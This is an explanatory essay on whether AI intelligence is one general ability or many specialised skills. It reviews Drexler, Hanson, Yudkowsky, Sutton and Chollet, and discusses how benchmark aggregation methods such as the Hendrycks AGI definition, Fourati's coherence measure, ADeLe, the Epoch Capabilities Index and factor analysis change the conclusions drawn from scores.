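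The proposal does usefully separate learning a task from doing it. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew this distinction earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observes that people call a child intelligent for the capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two, because a released version of a system can be fixed software that performs tasks without learning.

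*s*ⱼ(θ) describes what a network can do now, while *T*ⱼ describes how its score responds to further training. Two networks with identical scores could learn at very different speeds. One general learning method might also produce thousands of separate skills, so there could be a single ability to learn without a single ability to perform.

Goldfeder and colleagues come close to this position. They expect fast adaptation to come from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from structure in unlabelled data, for instance by predicting missing words. They argue that a system has to acquire generic knowledge before it can specialise in a wide range of tasks. The more tasks this shared knowledge helps a system learn quickly, the closer SAI comes to what others call general intelligence. But they resist the idea of a single mechanism and expect adaptation to require a variety of models.

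### Intelligence as a collection of tools

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that intelligence is mostly an accumulation of parts. In *Irreducible Detail*, he points to fields where general theories leave most of the detail unpredictable. Natural selection explains why ecosystems look roughly as they do, but an ecologist has to know a great deal about a particular forest to predict which species live there. Similarly, there seems to be no general way to break all codes, and code-breakers succeed by knowing many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. Hanson thinks the brain is smart because it contains many powerful modules, none fully general, and uses many of them on each task. He thinks having more and better modules matters more than how they are organised.

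Codes are a special case, though, because their designers work to defeat any general method of attack. Hanson's example of financial markets is similar, since traders exploit any simple rule for predicting prices until it stops working. Nobody is trying to defeat general methods in chemistry or plumbing, so they could work better there.

Hanson's modules resemble the overlapping mental processes in Thomson's theory, so Hanson's view is compatible with strong correlations between tests. Evidence for the statistical claim would not count against his view.

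Hanson set out this view in a long debate in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether a single AI project could rapidly overtake the rest of the world. According to Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, much of the disagreement was over the relative importance of architecture (the basic design of a mind) and content (the knowledge and skills it contains). Hanson argued that nobody could build a working cell or economy from a good design alone, and that the same was true of AI.

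Yudkowsky's counterexample was a human baby, which has a good architecture and takes in a lot of raw data. Hanson replied that babies also inherit much content, such as what to pay attention to, and that adults teach them. Yudkowsky expected an AI to need much less built-in information than a baby.

Hanson also calculated that twenty deep design insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. But he had seen no such series of insights in AI research, only variations on a few recycled designs that lacked content, and he doubted that evolution had found one. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he took the literature to show that human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in architecture.

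Language models have since shown that both men were partly right. Hanson was right that an AI would need enormous amounts of content, and Yudkowsky was right that its designers would not have to supply much of it directly, since a network starts with random weights and learns from text. The Cyc project took the opposite approach and built a vast database of logically connected facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, lists Yudkowsky's claim that Cyc was unpromising among the predictions that are easier to judge. None of this settles whether the content a network learns amounts to one ability or a large collection of tools.

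### General services without a general network

Drexler's case for specialisation starts with organisations. A chemical company needs people who understand organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Each person can learn one subject without the others because most of the knowledge in one has little bearing on the rest. Drexler thought that having one mind do all their daily work would bring little benefit, and he expected the same to be true of AI systems.

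He found a similar division of labour inside a neural network for translation. The network contained thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, and a managing component chose several for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the experts specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these roles. This is evidence of specialised parts, but the parts did not correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry, so it does not show that a network keeps separate abilities for different occupations.

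Drexler's alternative to a general AI agent is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large set of AI systems that each perform some range of tasks. He pictures the systems as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. If a new task falls in a gap between tiles, another system develops a service to fill it, which takes longer the first time. For Drexler, this open-ended capacity to develop new services is general intelligence. In his 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

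Like SAI, Drexler's proposal brings back generality, but as a property of the whole collection of networks. A company could use ten thousand narrow networks to perform almost any task, even though none of them was general by itself.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but single language models were translating, writing code and answering medical questions. His report had argued that building one general agent would be more complex than building a set of services, and he conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument. He noted that developers still adapted these models to particular tasks, which made them cheaper and more reliable, and concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

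### The case for a common core

Yudkowsky defends the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He holds that complicated thinking machines work because of a relatively simple core structure, and that without it there would be only unrelated solutions to particular problems. His colleague Nate Soares argues from evolution in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Humans landed on the Moon even though evolution had shaped their brains for problems quite different from rocket engineering, so whatever it built must also have worked on rockets.

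On this view, hard problems in different fields have much in common. Someone designing an engine and someone preparing a court case both have to break a goal into steps, notice when a step fails, and decide what to find out next. A mind that did these things well in one field could do them in another once it had learned the facts. By the same argument, if a neural network has to solve enough hard problems in training, a shared method should require fewer resources than a separate one for each problem.

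*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory essay, gives a useful definition of compact intelligence. Following Yudkowsky, it treats intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, where optimisation means steering towards a chosen outcome. Such intelligence is compact if a system can do this for real-world problems without being a combination of many narrow optimisers. The essay does not count AIXI as compact, even though it can be defined in a few lines, because a short description is not enough.

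The Moon landing is strong evidence against an extreme version of the case for many abilities, in which each part of the brain does only the task it evolved for. Evolution cannot have given humans a module for rocket engineering, so at least some parts of the brain must be reusable. But a brain with a hundred reusable tools could also have reached the Moon by combining them in new ways, which is roughly what Hanson believes. The project also relied on a huge organisation of specialists who had trained for years, as Drexler would point out. Still, almost any of those specialists could have learned a different job if they had started training for it as children. This suggests that humans have a broad capacity to learn, even if they don't use a single ability to perform every task.

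Language models, unlike early humans, train on text from nearly every field of human knowledge, so a model that solves chemistry problems has already trained on a great deal of chemistry. Competence in many fields is therefore weaker evidence of a single core ability in these models than it would be in an animal that had never encountered those fields.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), uses the history of AI to argue for generality. He says researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and general methods that used more computation eventually overtook those systems. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use ever more computation.

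Sutton's evidence is about methods, and a general method can produce narrow networks. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson for this reason. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from specializing in proteins.

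### Comparing general and specialised systems

Competitive programming offers a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three systems. o1 was a general language model that reasoned at length before answering. o1-ioi was a specialised copy of o1, with extra training on programming and a procedure designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked them to choose what to submit. o3 was a later general model that used no hand-designed procedure of this kind.

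At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 with the normal limit. It had learned some checks by itself, such as writing a simple, slow program to test the answers of a faster one.

The result supports Sutton, but o3 was also a newer model with more training. On Codeforces, a website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players, o1 had a rating of 1,673, o1-ioi 2,214 and o3 2,724. The specialised o1-ioi beat o1, the general model OpenAI built it from, by 541 points, and the newer general model, o3, beat o1-ioi by 510. OpenAI did not test a specialised version of o3, which might have done better still.

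In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, without special training for the event. But these models had trained on many other programming problems, so their success does not show that a general ability carried over from unrelated work.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example in favour of specialists is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. They still called it an archetypal example in February 2026, but their evidence is a 2021 paper that compared AlphaFold with other systems built for proteins. They cite no test of a general model on the same task. AlphaFold plausibly still leads in 2026, but the example shows the value of a focused project more clearly than it shows any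 disadvantage of generality.

Later work on AlphaFold also complicates the example. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It is still a specialist compared with a chatbot, but its developers reported that this one network was more accurate than many narrower tools, each built for a single kind of interaction.

A language model can also run AlphaFold as a tool. Together they can answer questions about law and predict the shape of a protein, as Drexler's services model would suggest, but the skill with proteins comes from AlphaFold's weights. A high score for the combination would therefore be almost no evidence that the language model itself had a general ability that extended to proteins.

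## Problems in measuring generality across tasks

Comparing how general two systems are is harder than comparing their skill at one task. Both o3 and o1-ioi attempted the same contest problems, so their scores show which is better at programming. To compare their generality, someone has to combine scores from many tasks into one number, which means choosing the tasks, the weight each one gets and the formula that combines them. Each choice can change which system ranks higher.

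### How the choices change the ranking

Suppose system A scores 90, 90 and 10 on three tasks, and system B scores 63 on all of them. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, puts A just ahead. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores, puts B far ahead because A's low score pulls down its product.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 63.3 | 63 |
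| Arithmetic mean, 34% of the weight on the third task | 62.8 | 63 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 43.3 | 63 |
| Arithmetic mean after adding a near-copy of the first task | 70 | 63 |

If the first task is an arithmetic test, the near-copy could be another arithmetic test with nearly the same questions. Adding it increases A's lead from 0.3 points to 7, although A has learned nothing new. Raising the third task's share of the weight from 33.3% to 34% would instead put B ahead.

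The choice of weights and average matters here because each system beats the other on some tasks. If A scored higher than B on every task, A would rank first under any weights and either kind of average. The problem is therefore serious only for systems with uneven abilities, and the abilities of current language models are very uneven.

### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of tasks from research on human intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills. To score AI systems against this definition, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses of mental tests. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below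 it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total. They adapted human tests to assess OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
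| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

An established theory makes it somewhat harder for developers to choose tasks that favor their own models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this advantage, because its proponents cannot revise the theory's list of domains. But the paper points out that they still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the scores.

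Researchers also decide which human abilities to leave out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensing and movement half the weight in its generality score, so a system with no body and full marks in every cognitive domain would score 50%.

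Weighting the ten domains equally gives odd weights to some of the abilities within them. Planning counts for 1% of the total score, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, because planning is one part of the reasoning domain and pointer control is one of ten speed tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

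### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

An arithmetic mean allows excellent mathematics to make up for a complete lack of memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores, and a lower *p* makes weak scores pull the average down more. Setting *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean. System A's harmonic mean is only 24.5. Fourati calculates *M*ₚ for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, so that no single value of *p* determines the score.

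| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. A more serious problem is that GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. That result depends heavily on the replacement value. Using 1% would give about 39%, and using one trillionth would give about 4%, even though no test of practical length could distinguish an ability of one in a million from one in a trillion.

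The measure is also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would be 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

Changing the tasks has a similar effect. Fourati applied the measure to 17 benchmarks from a Google DeepMind report, and the company's Gemini 3 Pro model scored 67%. GPT-5.1, an update to GPT-5, has a geometric mean of about 40% on the same benchmarks. Much of the difference between this and GPT-5's 16% comes from the choice of tasks, since none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from an earlier session.

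Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer to the model's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles than 58% is, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have removed the match.

Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the job. Someone who asks a chatbot a single chemistry question loses nothing if it forgets the conversation, but an assistant on a six-month project needs to remember the previous week's work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers give models very long inputs to make up for missing memory, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. These workarounds are expensive and have limits, so the arithmetic mean is too generous for some jobs, though a score near zero is too harsh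 for others.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet objects to any total of this kind because it measures skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy a high score on any task they know in advance, either by building in the necessary knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. His definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition comes with a formula, which averages the following quantity over a chosen set of tasks:

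value × skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*).

*P* (priors) is the share of the task's solution that the system contained before training. *E* (experience) is the amount of relevant new information it received during training, measured on the same scale. *GD* (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the solution that is missing from both the starting system and the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet measures all three with conditional complexity, written earlier as *K*(B | A). Training can go differently each time, so the formula also averages over the possible courses of training that reach the required skill.

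Suppose two systems each start with a tenth of the solution to a task (*P* = 0.1) and have a *GD* of 0.5. One absorbs all the useful information the first time, so *E* = 0.9 and the fraction is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The other learns more slowly and has to see much of the same information again, which raises *E* to 1.9 and lowers the fraction to 0.25. A third system has the whole solution built in, so its *GD* is zero and it gets no credit, however well it performs.

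This corrects for prior knowledge, which Goldfeder and colleagues' metric does not do, but only in principle, because nobody can compute the complexities exactly. Applying it to a language model would also require knowing how much of a task's solution was in the model's training text. As a practical alternative, Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as the idea that objects persist. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

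Chollet's formula for intelligence still needs a list of tasks and a value for each, and he calls the choice between different ranges of tasks "entirely subjective". He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale and uses the tasks that matter to humans as his reference. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a set of athletic tests would produce a general factor of fitness. But even the fittest person could not survive on Venus, so this fitness is general only within a limited range of environments.

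He thinks human thought has similar limits. People asked to draw the shortest route through a few dots on a page come close to the best answer. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple algorithm. The two tasks are about equally easy to describe, so comparing them provides a kind of evidence that LeCun's count of all possible functions could not.

### Separating generality from capability

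A total score also combines how much a system can do with how evenly it performs across tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate the two. A system with limited resources must fail at some level of difficulty, so they treat generality as success on all kinds of tasks up to that level. Capability is how far up the scale of difficulty the system succeeds.

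Two systems can have the same average score but differ in generality. For example, a test might contain 100 varied tasks, with ten at each level of difficulty from 1 to 10. System C solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, while System D solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50, but C is more general because its failures depend only on difficulty. D solves some tasks at level 10 and fails others at level 1, as a collection of narrow skills would. A weak system can be perfectly general in this sense if it solves all of the easiest tasks and nothing else.

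Each system gets two values, which do not depend on what other systems were tested. But the method needs a difficulty scale that applies to every task. Multiplying ten-digit numbers, for example, is hard for people but trivial for a pocket calculator. If human performance sets the scale, a machine can look narrow just because the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

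Lexin Zhou and colleagues replace the single scale with 18 separate scales in ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), a method published in *Nature* in 2026. According to a summary by the ADeLe Team, experts wrote a scoring guide for each of 18 demands, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. The researchers use these guides to rate how much of each a question requires. They then plot how often a model succeeds as each demand increases, which gives the model a profile of 18 abilities.

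They tested the profiles by predicting which questions 15 language models would answer correctly. One measure is how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 88% on new questions from tasks used to build the predictor and 85% on questions from new tasks. The lowest figure for any model on new tasks was 73%.

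The ratings also showed that benchmark names describe their contents poorly. The researchers compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the questions demanded. Nine of the 14 received a validity score of 0%, and the highest score was 40%. An average over benchmarks called "reasoning", "mathematics" and "science" may therefore give weight to abilities quite different from those named.

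ADeLe's list of 18 demands is still a choice, but researchers can test it by checking its predictions about new tasks, which they cannot do with the 10% weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The ADeLe Team considers the initial list less important than whether it predicts well. However, accurate predictions do not show that a model has 18 separate abilities. Reasoning and attention are different demands, but the two abilities could still rise together in every model that developers train.

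In the same summary, the ADeLe Team criticises factor analysis because it can only find abilities on which the test-takers differ. If every model in a group can spell perfectly and none can remember yesterday's conversation, neither ability will appear as a factor. The abilities that separate models change with every generation, and the team thinks this helps explain why different studies have found one, two or three factors. Lists of human abilities have the same problem, because a theory built on differences between people could miss a skill that nearly all people share but machines lack.

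### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids choosing weights by hand. It estimates them from a table of results, along with each model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The score is 50% when *C* equals *D*.

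This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 88% on the easier and 50% on the harder. Since σ(2) is 88% and σ(0) is 50%, the harder benchmark is 2 units more difficult. If a second model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which is σ(1), it is 1 unit more capable than the first. Its capability is then 3 units above the easier benchmark's difficulty, so the formula predicts it would score 95% there.

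No set of values fits real data perfectly, so a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared errors. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. GPT-5's value was about 2.65 in the original paper, and 150 after Epoch AI rescaled the index.

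On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues write that a single number does not completely capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity.

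The fit replaces explicit weights with ones that depend on which benchmarks are in the collection. Epoch AI later described a collection of 41. Two near-copies of a programming test contribute two sets of errors, so together they influence the estimates roughly twice as much as one test would. This is the same problem as with systems A and B, but harder to see. The ADeLe Team similarly objects that a model's value can change when other models and benchmarks are added.

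### Four axes for people and machines

A single number *C* for each test-taker fits the results badly when people are included. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written for science PhDs, while many language models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. If the slopes are positive, so that a higher *C* predicts a higher score on both tests, no choice of *C* values can rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on GPQA.

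In September 2026, researchers published a version of the ECI with four axes and nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that set how much it depends on each ability. The formula subtracts the benchmark's difficulty from the weighted sum of the abilities and converts the result into a score with an S-shaped curve.

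The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most. "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract puzzles, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" covers technical questions, "agentic capabilities" covers long practical tasks such as repairing software, and "legacy QA" covers mainly older question-and-answer tests. The best models were above every human level in scientific knowledge, though this reflects their breadth of recall more than an ability to do research. They were probably above the average person in fluid intelligence but below experts. On long practical tasks, they were about level with a skilled generalist.

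Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one axis did. But only 6% of the table's cells contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required the fit to place experts at least as high as generalists on every axis, and made it favor solutions in which each new release in a family of models was better than its predecessor. All ten runs then produced the same axes, but four still placed the human levels differently.

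These assumptions limit what the result can show about general ability. A model family may improve on several axes at once partly because the researchers built in an expectation of improvement. The legacy axis is also poorly measured, since nobody had run its most typical benchmarks on the leading models. The strongest and simplest finding, that different tests are hard for people and for language models, follows directly from the scores.

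The researchers also tried a version in which strength in one ability could not offset weakness in another, as Fourati would prefer. The fitting procedure failed to settle on an answer, which leaves this stricter view without support from benchmark scores. There was too little data for the failure to show that Fourati is wrong.

### Why the size of an improvement is unclear

Even a perfect ranking would not show how much better one system is than another. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that no existing measure of AI capability can show this. His argument depends on the difference between an order and an interval scale. Finishing positions in a race give only an order, since the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 is the same rise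 in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

Benchmark scores do not behave like an interval scale, on which equal differences in score would reflect equal differences in ability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better than one who gets 4, but few people would say 50% better. A ten-point gain on a benchmark might require a trivial improvement in ability or an enormous one, depending on the questions.

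The ECI converts scores into units of capability, but the size of those units depends on its S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is worth 1 unit and a rise from 88% to 98% is worth 1.9. With a straight line instead, the second rise would be worth less than half the first. Lewis reports that a straight line with limits at 0 and 100% fitted Ho and colleagues' data about as well as the curve did. The data therefore do not show which rise is the larger improvement.

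METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Lewis gives figures of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to what people mean by capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI rises roughly in line with this logarithm, so the same models can appear to improve steadily on a graph of the ECI and explosively on a graph of the time horizon.

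Lewis considers getting real intervals by selecting only benchmarks that have the same slope. Each extra unit of capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same amount on every question. Chess ratings have this property, since a 100-point lead gives the same chance of winning at any level. But while being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning games, being good at mathematics involves more than answering test questions. So the new scale would have true intervals only for the ability to answer those questions.

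Lewis's argument is not evidence against a general ability. If some quantity *G*(θ) predicts every score through rising curves, so does its square root or its logarithm, provided the values are positive and the curves change to match. The optimisation claim, that training can raise nearly all scores at once, also depends only on the order of scores, not on the size of the gains. The problem does affect claims about speed, such as that general ability doubled in a year or that progress is accelerating. It also affects averages, because an arithmetic mean counts a ten-point difference the same anywhere on the scale. System A leads system B by 0.3 points on ordinary scores, but by more than four if we average their log-odds and convert the results back to percentages.

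Temperature once posed the same difficulty. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands at a perfectly steady rate as it warms, and their rates vary differently, so a degree on a mercury thermometer did not match a degree on an alcohol one. Physicists resolved this over a long period by improving their instruments and theories together. Lewis thinks something similar could happen for AI, because researchers can reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. But they have few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling of water, and their instruments give far more inconsistent results than mercury and alcohol thermometers did.

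## Whether benchmark scores share one general factor

The statistical claim is only that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on most others. Researchers can check this by calculating correlations, and the claim does not require a scale of capability with equal intervals. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores fit a rising straight line exactly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Psychologists have applied this method to people for more than a century, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

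### Spearman's correlations

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's performance in school subjects with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. The table shows the correlations between six measures, with each measure's loading in the last column.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
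| Classics | | | | | | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | | | | | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | 0.75 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between Classics and pitch. In Spearman's model, each measure depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to it. A measure's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two measures equals the product of their loadings. For English and pitch, the product is 0.80 × 0.67 = 0.54, which matches the table. For maths and music it is 0.49, compared with 0.51 in the table.

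A statistician extracts a general factor by finding the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. Here, six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06. The square of each loading is the share of that measure's variation that *g* accounts for, and these shares average 63%. In modern studies of people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

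Many studies of AI models use principal components instead, which Shalizi (2016) describes as purely algebraic in *Factor Models*. Each component captures as much as possible of the variation left by the earlier ones, and the amount it captures is its eigenvalue. For standardised scores, the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. Two tests with a correlation of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variation.

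This calculation produces a first component from any table of scores, even one filled with random numbers. If all the correlations are positive, every test has a positive weight in that component, so researchers who find a general factor learn nothing beyond the fact that the correlations are positive. They do learn from the calculation how much of the variation a single dimension captures.

### Thomson's model

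Godfrey Thomson's theory of overlapping samples can explain the same correlations as *g*. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test draws on a random selection of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements. Test 1 draws on a share *p*₁ = 0.6 of the elements, or about 600, and test 2 on a share *p*₂ = 0.5, or about 500. On average, the two tests have 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 300 elements in common.

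If each element varies equally between people, with a variance of 1, the two scores have variances of 600 and 500. Their covariance is 300, since only the shared elements make them vary together. The correlation is therefore

300 / √(600 × 500) = 0.55.

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that the number of elements cancels out, and the expected correlation is always √(*p*₁*p*₂). This equals √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, which has the same form as the product of two loadings in Spearman's model. An analyst would report general factor loadings of 0.77 for test 1 and 0.71 for test 2, although no element has more than a tiny influence on either score. The correlation varies slightly depending on which elements are selected, but this variation shrinks as the number of elements grows.

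Spearman checked for a general factor by comparing the correlations among four tests at a time. If a single factor explains all the correlations, then *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ = *r*₂₃*r*₁₄, where *r*₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3, and so on. Thomson's model also satisfies this equation, because both products equal √(*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄). Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that the two models are "statistically indistinguishable" but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

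Tredoux objects that Thomson merely restated *g*. Thomson's correlations appear only if every element can help with any test, and Tredoux argues that such elements are simply small units of general ability. He is right that the model assumes a common pool. If verbal tests drew on one set of elements and spatial tests on another, the two kinds of test would be uncorrelated. But scores improve differently in the two models. Raising *g* raises every score. In Thomson's model, strengthening ten of the 1,000 elements barely changes any score, and raising all the scores substantially would mean improving hundreds of elements separately.

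*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that individual scores might distinguish the models even though correlations cannot. If one factor underlies ten tests, people's expected scores fall along a single line in a ten-dimensional space, whereas if there are many elements, they can fall anywhere in that space. This is only a proposal, and abilities specific to each test and random errors would blur the difference.

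Thomson's model fits some human data poorly. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem to need many of the same elements, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Vocabulary tests and abstract visual puzzles look very different, but their scores correlate strongly. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like mutualism, it does without a single general ability. In their theory, tests draw on many processes, but most tests need the same few that control attention, so a weakness in those few limits performance on most tests.

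### Early studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a benchmark that gives many models the same tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that three factors described the scores better than one: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Together, the three accounted for 82% of the variation.

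The three factors were positively correlated, but unevenly. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51, while the correlation between language modelling and reasoning was only 0.22, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches them to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. If training could change only one underlying ability, it should not have opposite effects on two kinds of task. But this was a comparison between different models, so instruction tuning may not have caused the difference. The loss in language modelling also may not matter to users, since predicting the next word of a tweet is of little use in a chatbot.

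The estimates were unreliable because there were almost as many tasks as models. The three-factor model scored 0.26 on a standard measure of misfit, where values up to 0.08 are usually acceptable. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped most of the tasks similarly.

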